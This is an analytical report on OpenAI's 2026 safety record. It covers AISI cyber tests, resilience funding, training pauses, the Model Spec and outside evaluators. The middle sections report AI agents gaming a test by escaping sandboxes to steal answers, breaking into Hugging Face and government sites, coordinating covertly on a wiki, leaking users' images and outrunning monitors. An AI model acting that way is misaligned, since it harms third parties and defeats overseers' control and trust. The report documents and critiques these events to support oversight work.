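AISI's next set of tests showed how quickly AI models are getting better at cyberattacks. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the practices security experts recommend.

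Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its runs that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
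| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its simulated networks. AISI said the results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models as Critical in cybersecurity.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were switched off, so the public would not get the same performance from the released versions. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

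Switching off the safeguards makes the test more relevant to resilience, because a criminal using a comparable open-weight model would face none either. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. The lack of a security team matters more, because AISI tested only whether a well-built network could keep the models out, which it could not. AISI did not test whether alert staff would have caught them during the 15 hours that a typical run took, so detection may still offer protection that good construction alone did not.

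*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, describes another outside test, which used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the Hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the Elite ones. Very strong defences could therefore still hold in September, though few water utilities have them.

In response to the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to expose less to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Organisations can remove a target by disconnecting a system that doesn't need to be online, without using AI or finding the system's flaws first.

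### What OpenAI and its Foundation have promised

OpenAI and the Foundation have made large commitments to resilience, some in money and others in access to OpenAI's products. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who moved to the Foundation in March 2026 to lead its resilience programme, named four areas in June: biological defence, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* adds cybersecurity to the areas the Foundation had announced in March, so the programme now covers both of Altman's examples.

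| Sum | Source | What it covers | Form | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | Foundation | AI resilience, life sciences and curing diseases | Money | Planned for "the years ahead" |
| At least $1 billion | Foundation | Those areas, jobs and other programmes | Money | Planned for the year from March 2026 |
| More than $130 million | Foundation | AI resilience alone | Grants | Foundation was finalising them in June 2026 |
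| $1 billion | OpenAI | Cyberdefence of essential services | Subsidised access, training and support | Offered in September 2026, for use within six months |
| No sum stated | OpenAI | Rosalind Biodefense | Free model access and launch support | Open to applicants |

The Foundation's sums overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. Only the $130 million is for resilience alone, and it equals about 0.5 per cent of the $25 billion plan. That money is better described as planned than as spent, because at the start of October the latest resilience news on the OpenAI Foundation home page was still Zaremba's June essay, in which he promised to name the recipients soon.

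The Foundation has moved faster in other areas. It announced $100 million for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's in April and $250 million for work on jobs and the economy in May, according to *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (Heath, 2026). It had also awarded $50 million to community organisations through a separate fund, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. These grants may do good, but they don't protect infrastructure such as power grids from attack.

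OpenAI's $1 billion offer, Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, has a clearer purpose and a deadline. It prioritises American water systems, electricity grids, local governments, small banks, nonprofits and open-source software maintainers. OpenAI had already approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, its programme that lets verified defenders use its cyber models. It is also training defenders through a centre that shares threat information among thousands of American public bodies.

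The help comes largely as credits for OpenAI's models. Organisations have to apply, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. OpenAI did not publish how much of the billion dollars is credit and how much is training, or whether it values the credits at their selling price. If a model's use sells for $100 and costs $40 to provide, for example, a billion dollars of credits valued at the selling price would cost the company $400 million.

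For a small utility, the form of the help matters as much as the amount. The utility can use credits to find a flaw in a forty-year-old control system, but it may need a new system and an engineer to install it, and credits can't pay for either. OpenAI partly recognises this by offering training and technical assistance. The six-month deadline is more helpful than a vague promise for "the years ahead" because open-weight models trail the leading models by roughly that long. Still, OpenAI announced the offer on the day it released GPT-6 Astra, so defenders have only that lag in which to prepare before attackers can use a comparable open-weight model.

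### Fire, electricity and the speed of AI

Zaremba defends the approach by comparing AI with fire and electricity. "There is no way to align fire," he told Heath. Fire kept people warm but also burned down cities, until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. Electricity killed workers and bystanders after Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station lit part of Manhattan in 1882. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing laboratories and a national code eventually made it safe enough for a child to use a light switch.

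The comparison with electricity is right about institutions. No power company could have made electricity safe on its own, because safety also depended on builders, inspectors, insurers and schools. The comparison also explains why even perfectly aligned models would not solve every problem. Zaremba's example is that people may lose their jobs to a model that does exactly what its users ask.

But several of the measures he lists changed the dangerous product itself. Insulation makes a wire safer, and independent laboratories test appliances before anyone plugs them in. Altman and his chief scientist, Pachocki, have a similar difficulty when they illustrate resilience with cars, because they mention seatbelts and crash testing alongside traffic laws and roads. The history of these technologies supports strict product standards as much as it supports building a resilient society around the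 product.

AI misuse also differs from fire because attackers look for the targets with the weakest protection. If a country secures 90 per cent of its water systems, attacks may concentrate on the rest. People learned to prevent fires after seeing cities burn, and it would be too dangerous to learn about engineered pandemics the same way.

Zaremba himself raises the most serious difficulty. He writes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, but AI is advancing within years, so society has to build its defences alongside the technology. He does not say what should happen if it can't. Altman and Pachocki come closer to an answer by proposing an international body that could, among other things, slow frontier development so that resilience can keep pace. In doing so, they accept that money and tools may not be enough, and that developers may sometimes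 have to wait for the rest of society.

### Who pays and who profits

Utilities, hospitals and taxpayers pay to adapt to more capable AI models, while developers collect the revenue from them. A water company, for example, has to pay to replace old software that an AI developer has made dangerous, though it had no say in the matter. OpenAI says its models' growing abilities and those of its rivals put "every organization on notice". Axios observed in *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) that the organisations that run essential services have long lacked the money, staff and time to defend themselves.

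The NCSC's diagnosis gives OpenAI a partial answer. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* says that years of "tech on the cheap" left British organisations exposed, and Horne stresses that AI is exploiting weaknesses people had tolerated for too long. Other developers, including some that offer no help, would also have reached these capabilities soon. OpenAI could fairly add that it is helping to pay to fix these weaknesses.

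That answer addresses responsibility for the flaws better than responsibility for the short time to fix them. A utility that skimped on security is responsible for its old software, but it might have replaced that software over five years, and AI developers have given it months. OpenAI's contribution is also small relative to its revenue. Even if the billion dollars in credits cost OpenAI their full price, that is about one week's sales at the revenue it reported in late 2026.

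Offering help as subsidised credits invites a second complaint, that OpenAI sells the defence against a danger it helps to create. When the credits run out, a utility that has built its security around Daybreak will have a strong reason to become a paying customer. A week after the offer, OpenAI gave government defenders half-price access to Daybreak Blue, which supports common defensive work, but kept the standard commercial price for Daybreak Red, the specialised models for more demanding tasks. Business partners had also built more than 35 products and services on OpenAI's cyber models.

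A company can profit from a defence that people need, as vaccine makers do, and defenders would be worse off if OpenAI kept its best models from them. OpenAI has also published the design of its own system for finding and repairing flaws so that others can copy it. But OpenAI also releases the technology that creates the danger, which vaccine makers don't usually do. It could weaken the complaint considerably by letting recipients spend its billion on rival tools or engineers' wages. The Foundation's grants could do this if enough of them went to infrastructure operators.

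### Resilience against a model out of control

Resilience works best against harms that are limited, visible and possible to recover from. The harms caused by a model that has escaped human control might have none of these qualities, and stockpiling masks or patching software would not restore control. The model could conceal its actions, copy itself to other computers, and adapt to each new defence faster than people could build the next.

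Altman says resilience is not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and model safety is one of the Foundation's four areas. Zaremba wants the Foundation's model safety money to support independent evaluators and alignment research that anybody can use. This would help with loss of control by making models safer, which is the older strategy with a new label. The money is therefore better counted separately from OpenAI's spending on societal resilience.

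Ordinary defences offer some protection against models that misbehave today. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys. Better security practices by the owners would have stopped many of these models, as they would have stopped a human intruder. The break-in at Zero Energy shows how quickly that protection can become inadequate, because the models involved did not depend on the owner being careless.

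Faster defence may also increase the danger. If attackers use AI agents that work in minutes, defenders will want agents that can change live systems without waiting for a person. Chismon says nobody has yet made this safe enough to rely on, although the NCSC is building a national system intended to do it. Bernardi and colleagues list a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers as one of three examples of risks that call for adaptation. An electricity grid that only AI agents could defend would be better protected from criminals, but its operators would depend on those agents being aligned.

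## Whether OpenAI changes course when the evidence calls for it

Under the principle of adaptability, Altman writes that OpenAI must be ready to update its positions as it learns. The company had good reason to do so in the following months. Its models attacked another company in July 2026, and OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models. It also promised new safety rules and rewrote its description of how its models should behave.

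A company can change course without having learned anything. A developer that drops a slow safety test may have found that the test never caught a fault, or may have watched a rival launch without such a test, and it could word its announcement the same way in either case. Pressure can also push a company towards caution. If lawmakers are angry, it might announce a precaution and let it lapse once they lose interest.

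### A test for changes of course

Five questions help to tell learning from giving way to pressure:

1. Did OpenAI name the evidence? A company that has learned something can usually say what it was.
2. Did OpenAI announce the change, and early enough for anybody to object?
3. Did the change tighten safeguards or loosen them? Loosening tends to suit a company's commercial interests, so it needs stronger evidence.
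4. Who outside OpenAI could check the evidence and the change?
5. What would reverse it? If OpenAI states a condition, outsiders can see whether it waited until the condition was met.

A change made under pressure may still be right, so no single answer settles whether OpenAI changes course when the evidence calls for it. It also matters when the evidence first reached the company, because responding to a new warning deserves more credit than responding the same way to a warning two months old.

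### From the July attack to the October restart

OpenAI was testing whether its models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models worked as AI agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. They were supposed to stay inside isolated test environments, but they got out, and in July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. When they couldn't solve a task, many looked for the answer on other companies' computers instead of stopping. A model built only for internal research did most of the damage.

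| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that agents caused, makes repairs and resumes the tests |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI traces the intrusion to its own agents and says so publicly |
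| Late July | OpenAI begins a two-week training pause |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces the pause and new safeguards |
| 20 September | An agent gets out of a test environment again |
| 25 September | OpenAI discloses the second incident and a second pause |
| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |
| 23 October | OpenAI announces that it has resumed |

The first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that it had paused "some aspects" of training. Other work stopped for longer. OpenAI suspended research jobs in which a model could run code or reach the internet, and checked each one before letting it continue. On 18 August, many jobs involving Astra were still on hold, as was the largest training run OpenAI had planned.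 Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety.

The safeguards OpenAI announced on 18 August had three parts. OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and began using its own models to attack them continuously to find weak points. It required stronger evidence throughout training that a model was behaving as intended. It also extended its automated monitoring, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had 30 minutes to establish that the alarm was false, and they were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't.

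The incident of 20 September did far less damage. An agent working on an information-search task sent questions to a public chatbot, though it had no permission to use the internet. But this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since introducing the new safeguards, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, took it as a sign that the safeguards were insufficient.

According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), the monitors identified the behaviour in under 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. The August rule gave staff half an hour for the most serious kind of alert, so if this was one, the agent ran for about two hours too long. OpenAI acknowledged that both its network restrictions and its mechanism for stopping a run automatically had failed. In November it announced Control Room, which it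 described as a new way to "track and stop" AI workloads.

The second pause went further than the first, because OpenAI stopped internal use of its most capable models as well as training. OpenAI required itself to confirm that it had closed the gap and to run more attack tests on the whole system before resuming. In a separate statement, quoted in the Associated Press report *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, published by KQED, the company said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

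OpenAI then had its own agents attack its training environment. After July it had kept a few services with outside connections because it needed them to run and record experiments. The agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026). OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and told its suppliers what it had found.

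When reinforcement learning resumed, the models had no access to the live internet and practised on stored copies of web pages instead. OpenAI described this change on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The restriction is to last until OpenAI judges that it can prevent unauthorised actions online.

### Two readings of the pauses

| Question | First pause | Second pause |
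|---|---|---|
| Evidence named | The July attack and early signs of Astra's abilities | The escape of 20 September |
| Announced | About four weeks after the attack came to light | Five days after the escape |
| Direction | Tightened safeguards | Tightened them further |
| Outside check | Two research groups investigated the models' behaviour | The same groups looked for flaws in OpenAI's systems |
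| Condition for resuming | More secure systems and wider monitoring, with no stated standard | A confirmed repair and more attack tests, both judged by OpenAI |

On this record OpenAI does fairly well. Both times it named specific evidence and made its safeguards stricter. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a third of the time between the discovery of the attack on 20 July and the restart on 1 October. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but published no figure, and its commercial products stayed on sale throughout.

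OpenAI's report on the July attack also includes details that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. OpenAI already had monitors that could have caught the agents, but had not switched them on for these tests. With the monitoring it uses now, it would have received an alert more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had left those protections off to measure what the models could do.

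OpenAI also found a problem in its training. During one run, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment, and the training rewarded them for it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that this may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the attack. A more isolated test environment would not correct a habit a model learned in training, so this finding justified changing the training too.

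METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the models' behaviour and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's, so readers did not have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

The case against OpenAI begins in May, when one of its teams saw agents getting unauthorised internet access. This was about seven weeks before the company traced the Hugging Face attack to its own models. A different group dealt with the outage on 5 July. OpenAI already had evidence that called for a pause, but the group's leaders, who could have ordered one, did not grasp what the first team had seen. They let the tests resume after making repairs, and the agents attacked Hugging Face within a week.

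Outsiders had also noticed problems. Hugging Face's staff and agents had detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, as OpenAI acknowledged in July, and Hugging Face told the public five days before OpenAI did. OpenAI agents had been writing messages to one another on a German wiki. According to SiliconANGLE, they began on 24 May, and a volunteer moderator noticed the messages in June and started deleting them. Visitors from OpenAI's network, browsing the way a person would, first appeared on 21 June, and the edits stopped the next day. This suggests somebody at the company knew about the wiki almost three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki activity for weeks.

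OpenAI said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question", meaning that it described such behaviour in technical reports on its models instead of handling it as a security problem. It said this changed in 2026 because misaligned models had begun to affect the real world. That is a sensible reason to change course, but the wiki was already part of the real world in May, so the same reason applied then.

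After July, OpenAI searched its records and acknowledged dozens more incidents, including cyberattacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. In some cases, its agents had posted ChatGPT users' private images on the internet. By late October, it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity, according to a Reuters report published by KSL, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

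The search may not have found everything. Transluce, an independent research group, said an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. It also said agents that appeared to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed either finding when the reports came out.

Whether the second pause was a response to evidence or to pressure depends partly on when it began. The Associated Press placed the decision on 25 September, a few hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, and while lawmakers were urging AI developers to slow down. Radar Digital counted 11 days of suspension before 1 October, which would put the start on 20 September, the day of the escape. The earlier date seems more likely. Writing about the incident after the disclosure, OpenAI's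 Micah Carroll said that use of the most capable models "remains stopped", so OpenAI had probably halted at least some of the work before the bad publicity.

The restarts are harder to defend than the pauses. OpenAI announced the first pause after its two weeks were over, and the October restart 22 days after it happened, so outsiders could not examine the evidence for resuming and object before either restart. The day before the October announcement, METR and Redwood said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. If any of those were still open on 1 October, OpenAI declared its conditions met too soon.

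Overall, OpenAI acted quickly and made some sacrifices once its leaders understood that its models had done harm. It responded much less well to the earlier warnings, when nobody outside the company was asking it to stop. It has since written clearer rules on when staff must pass a concern upwards, who can stop a run and who may approve restarting it. Those rules address that failure, but the delay on 20 September shows that they did not yet work reliably.

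### David Robinson's resignation

By early October, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

The two pauses support OpenAI's reply, at least about slowing down. They are a weaker answer to a complaint about culture, which concerns how people behave before an emergency. The warning that got lost between late May and July and the silence over the wiki both fit Robinson's description. But large organisations also lose track of warnings for more ordinary reasons, such as teams not reading each other's reports. One departing employee's judgement can't establish which explanation is right, even though few people were better placed to see how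 OpenAI handled evidence about safety.

A warning that is expensive to act on and unknown outside the company will be a better test of OpenAI's culture. OpenAI has at least one such case in its favour, when it suspended internal access to its long-running model until it had added safeguards. But the public knows about that case only because OpenAI chose to describe it, and would not know if the company had ignored a similar warning.

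### The Preparedness Framework and careless rivals

OpenAI also changes course by rewriting its rules. In the 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, it allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they were.

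There is a reasonable argument for this. If anyone can download a model that helps with a particular kind of attack, OpenAI's refusals will stop few attackers, because they can use that model instead, but will still hinder researchers and security staff. A rival's release is therefore evidence about how much good a safeguard does.

But the same release also puts commercial pressure on OpenAI. The company would be loosening its rules when keeping them might lose it customers, and it would itself judge whether the danger had changed. A model released carelessly by a small developer might have a few thousand users, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions, so OpenAI could add a great deal of risk by matching it, even though the ability was already available elsewhere.

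OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can relax its safeguards, but that limit depends on the rival's conduct. If every developer adopted the same rule, the field could end up only slightly more careful than its least careful member.

The provision does better on the five questions than its critics might expect. It specifies the kind of evidence OpenAI would need, requires a public acknowledgement, and gives outsiders some information to check. But it does not commit OpenAI to restoring the original safeguards if the rival withdraws or improves its model. OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under the provision, and the changes it announced in 2026, after attacks by its models, strengthened its safeguards.

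After those attacks, OpenAI decided that the framework was out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August it was rewriting the document. The evidence clearly supported a rewrite, because the Hugging Face attack happened during internal testing, where the framework calls for safeguards only at the Critical level, and Astra was about to become the first model to reach that level.

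OpenAI was slow to publish the new version. Its *Safety* news page lists nine posts between 7 October and 9 November, none of them a revised framework. OpenAI released Astra in the meantime.

Taking time has some merit, since rules written a few days after an accident tend to prevent only that accident. But until OpenAI finishes the new version, the alert deadlines, the ban on internet access and the other 2026 measures are backed only by announcements, and the company could relax them without amending any formal rule. OpenAI has written that it uses the Preparedness Framework to define practices that go beyond what the law requires, and most of these measures do. In late September it also proposed requiring developers to have safety documentation before continuing a frontier training run. If OpenAI wrote that requirement into the framework and applied it to itself, the requirement would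 be a firm condition for any future restart.

### The Model Spec of October 2026

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026 groups the guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because more capable models take actions with larger consequences and meet situations that their instructions don't cover. They therefore need to understand what people want and value, as well as the literal words of a request.

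The new version adds a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or shut them down, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026). The agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer had worked round the controls meant to contain them, so this principle tightens the rules where they had failed most visibly.

Other parts are looser, at least in form. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI added guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to work out what a person intends, and retired much of its detailed advice on style. Dropping style advice does no harm to safety, but relying more on a model's judgement might, because outsiders can test a specific rule more easily than a value. A single revealed password shows that a model broke a rule against revealing it, whereas people can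 argue about whether almost any answer meets an instruction to act with care.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old line by line and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main criticism was that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. This weakens the argument for relying on judgement, because judgement is meant for those cases.

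Outsiders can easily examine the text of the revision. OpenAI announced it the day it was released, dated the version and gave reasons, and Mowshowitz was able to publish his comparison within a week. Only tests can show whether the models behave as the Spec describes. The evidence behind the change is also more general than it was for the pauses. OpenAI points to a trend in what models can do, which provides neither a specific finding to check nor a condition under which the company would return to more detailed rules. However, the revision shows little sign of commercial pressure, which would be an unlikely reason to add the principle on shutdown.

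### The April principles and the trade-off Altman imagined

OpenAI does not appear to have amended the 2026 principles. A 26 August copy of Altman's post has the original wording, and OpenAI's safety posts from October and early November do not include a new version. Altman's promise to explain changes to the company's operating principles has therefore not been clearly tested. The August announcement came close to testing it. OpenAI wrote that it was important to be transparent about how its approach was changing, and it explained what had changed and why. But the changes were to working practices, and OpenAI did not connect them to the principles.

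There was a case for amending the adaptability principle, because Altman's passage on it is mainly about learning from released systems, while the most important lessons of 2026 came from models that OpenAI had not released, including one it never meant to release. The company changed its practice in response to this evidence but did not amend the principle.

Altman's one example of adaptability was that OpenAI might some day have to trade some user empowerment for more resilience. OpenAI has restricted what users can do, but it does not seem to have described any restriction as that trade. Twelve days before Altman's post, it said it would release its latest cybersecurity model to only a limited number of partners (AFP, 2026). Anthropic had restricted a similar model the week before, so caution can spread between rivals, as carelessness can. OpenAI presented the limit as a step towards making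 such tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse". It restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities in September on similar terms.

In both cases OpenAI held back a new ability, and users kept everything they already had. Altman's trade-off would be more painful if it meant removing something people already relied on, such as a coding tool that proved too useful to attackers. OpenAI would then have to tell paying customers that they were losing a product for the sake of everyone else's safety.

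OpenAI did give up its own training time in 2026. Altman had only hinted at this in April, when he wrote that the company might have to work with others to solve serious problems before going further.

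## Whether OpenAI works with governments and rival developers

OpenAI paused its training twice in 2026, and both times it decided on its own when to resume. Working with governments and rivals would give them some influence over such decisions. The table lists five forms of cooperation, from least to most binding on OpenAI.

| Form of cooperation | OpenAI's main acts since April 2026 | How far they bind OpenAI |
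|---|---|---|
| Advice | June policy agenda, September standards paper, UN address | Not at all |
| Information sharing | Reports on its agents' attacks, figures on its models' progress | OpenAI chooses what to share |
| Outside testing | Tests by British and American institutes, four embedded assessors | Testers can publish bad results, within agreed restrictions |
| Agreed standards | White House Accord, work with standards bodies | A promise to develop and follow good practice |
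| Enforceable limits | Support for state and federal laws, proposal of 30 November | Only where a law is already in force |

A company loses nothing if a government ignores its advice, but an enforceable limit has a judge and a penalty, so it can stop the company from doing something it wants to do. Most of OpenAI's activity since April has been near the top of the table.

### Advice and standards

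In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI asked Congress to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the main federal body for the safety of the most capable models. It wanted CAISI to build up a system of independent assessors and to track progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published the same day, added a resilience plan for the whole federal government.

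OpenAI's international proposals had started a few weeks earlier, in May, when it backed a global AI body that the United States would lead and China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In July Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and analyse risks. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. This access would give them a reason to comply, but it is also something OpenAI sells.

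In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for shared rules on when development should slow or stop. He offered to start work on voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". He also wrote that if developers could not meet a safety requirement without slowing down, they should put the requirement first.

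Twelve days later, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, common ways to measure AI progress, and common rules for reporting incidents. Common measurements matter because governments can't compare two developers that test their models differently. The News International's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the standards to cover recursive self-improvement. Curi (2026) noted in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways* that OpenAI's paper followed talks between the United States and China.

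Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, and he called for global standards, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). Taken literally, the first statement would require OpenAI to stop altogether, because it can't show that the risk is zero. An OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment three days before the speech. OpenAI did not tell the public until two days after the speech, so delegates who relied on public information could not have asked Altman about the escape.

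OpenAI has given this kind of advice since at least 2023, when it called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems in *Governance of superintelligence* but admitted that it did not know how to design that oversight. Its explicit call for rules on slowing down is new in 2026.

OpenAI's work on agreed standards is less visible. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the company's part in the Appia Foundation, which wants developers' safety practices to work across companies and countries, and in the international committee that writes technical standards for AI. Developers also agreed under the White House Accord to establish safety standards and best practices. Critics can cite these promises, but the developers write much of the content.

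### Testing by outsiders

OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and with AISI, its British counterpart. AISI has published results that reflect badly on the company, including GPT-6 Astra's attacks on software projects outside its assignment, so the agreements give the public real information. But they don't let either institute force OpenAI to hand over a model. OpenAI has asked Congress to make CAISI's tests compulsory, which would change that for CAISI.

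Private testers often have little time. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, had eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR had two weeks with an earlier coding model. Anthropic gave outside testers about a week with some of its models, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI.

The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, including OpenAI, also kept considerable control over it. Any of them could have withdrawn partway through, and METR let them remove non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a removal only when it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions.

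Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model is too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose during development, so a test just before release could not have caught it. Apollo proposes embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside the company with the same access as employees.

On 12 September, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

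| Assessor | What it examines | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with a handful of models |
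| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessors can see things that earlier testers usually could not, such as unfinished versions of models, training records and unedited chains of thought. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely unfavourable findings.

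The terms still favour OpenAI. It can request redactions and delays before an assessor publishes. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI also approves individual staff members and decides whether to grant more access. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Transluce's agreement contains the most serious restriction. Transluce may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. If it found another internal research model behaving like the one behind most of the damage in July, it could not tell the public, though it could tell the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the full report and can halt a release. The assessment is therefore more useful as a check on OpenAI's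 management than as a source of public evidence.

Altman has not yet kept his September promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that of an "employee-like" assessor. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. She also said that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It added that assessors could ask to speak to people it had not already approved.

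Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to. But he noted that the company presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

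### Laws and political money

OpenAI's record on legislation is the main evidence against its claim to want binding rules. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which called for outside audits of the most capable models, incident reports, safety measures before release and protection for whistleblowers. OpenAI lobbied the governor to veto the bill, and he did, according to Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age is a Policymercial*. The article points out that OpenAI itself has since proposed audits and incident reporting.

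OpenAI has long preferred that Congress make these rules, so one explanation is that it objected to a state doing so. But by 2026 it also supported state laws, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Lehane endorsed four more California bills in September. He acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them before and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Lehane thus gave a reason for the change, as the adaptability principle requires.

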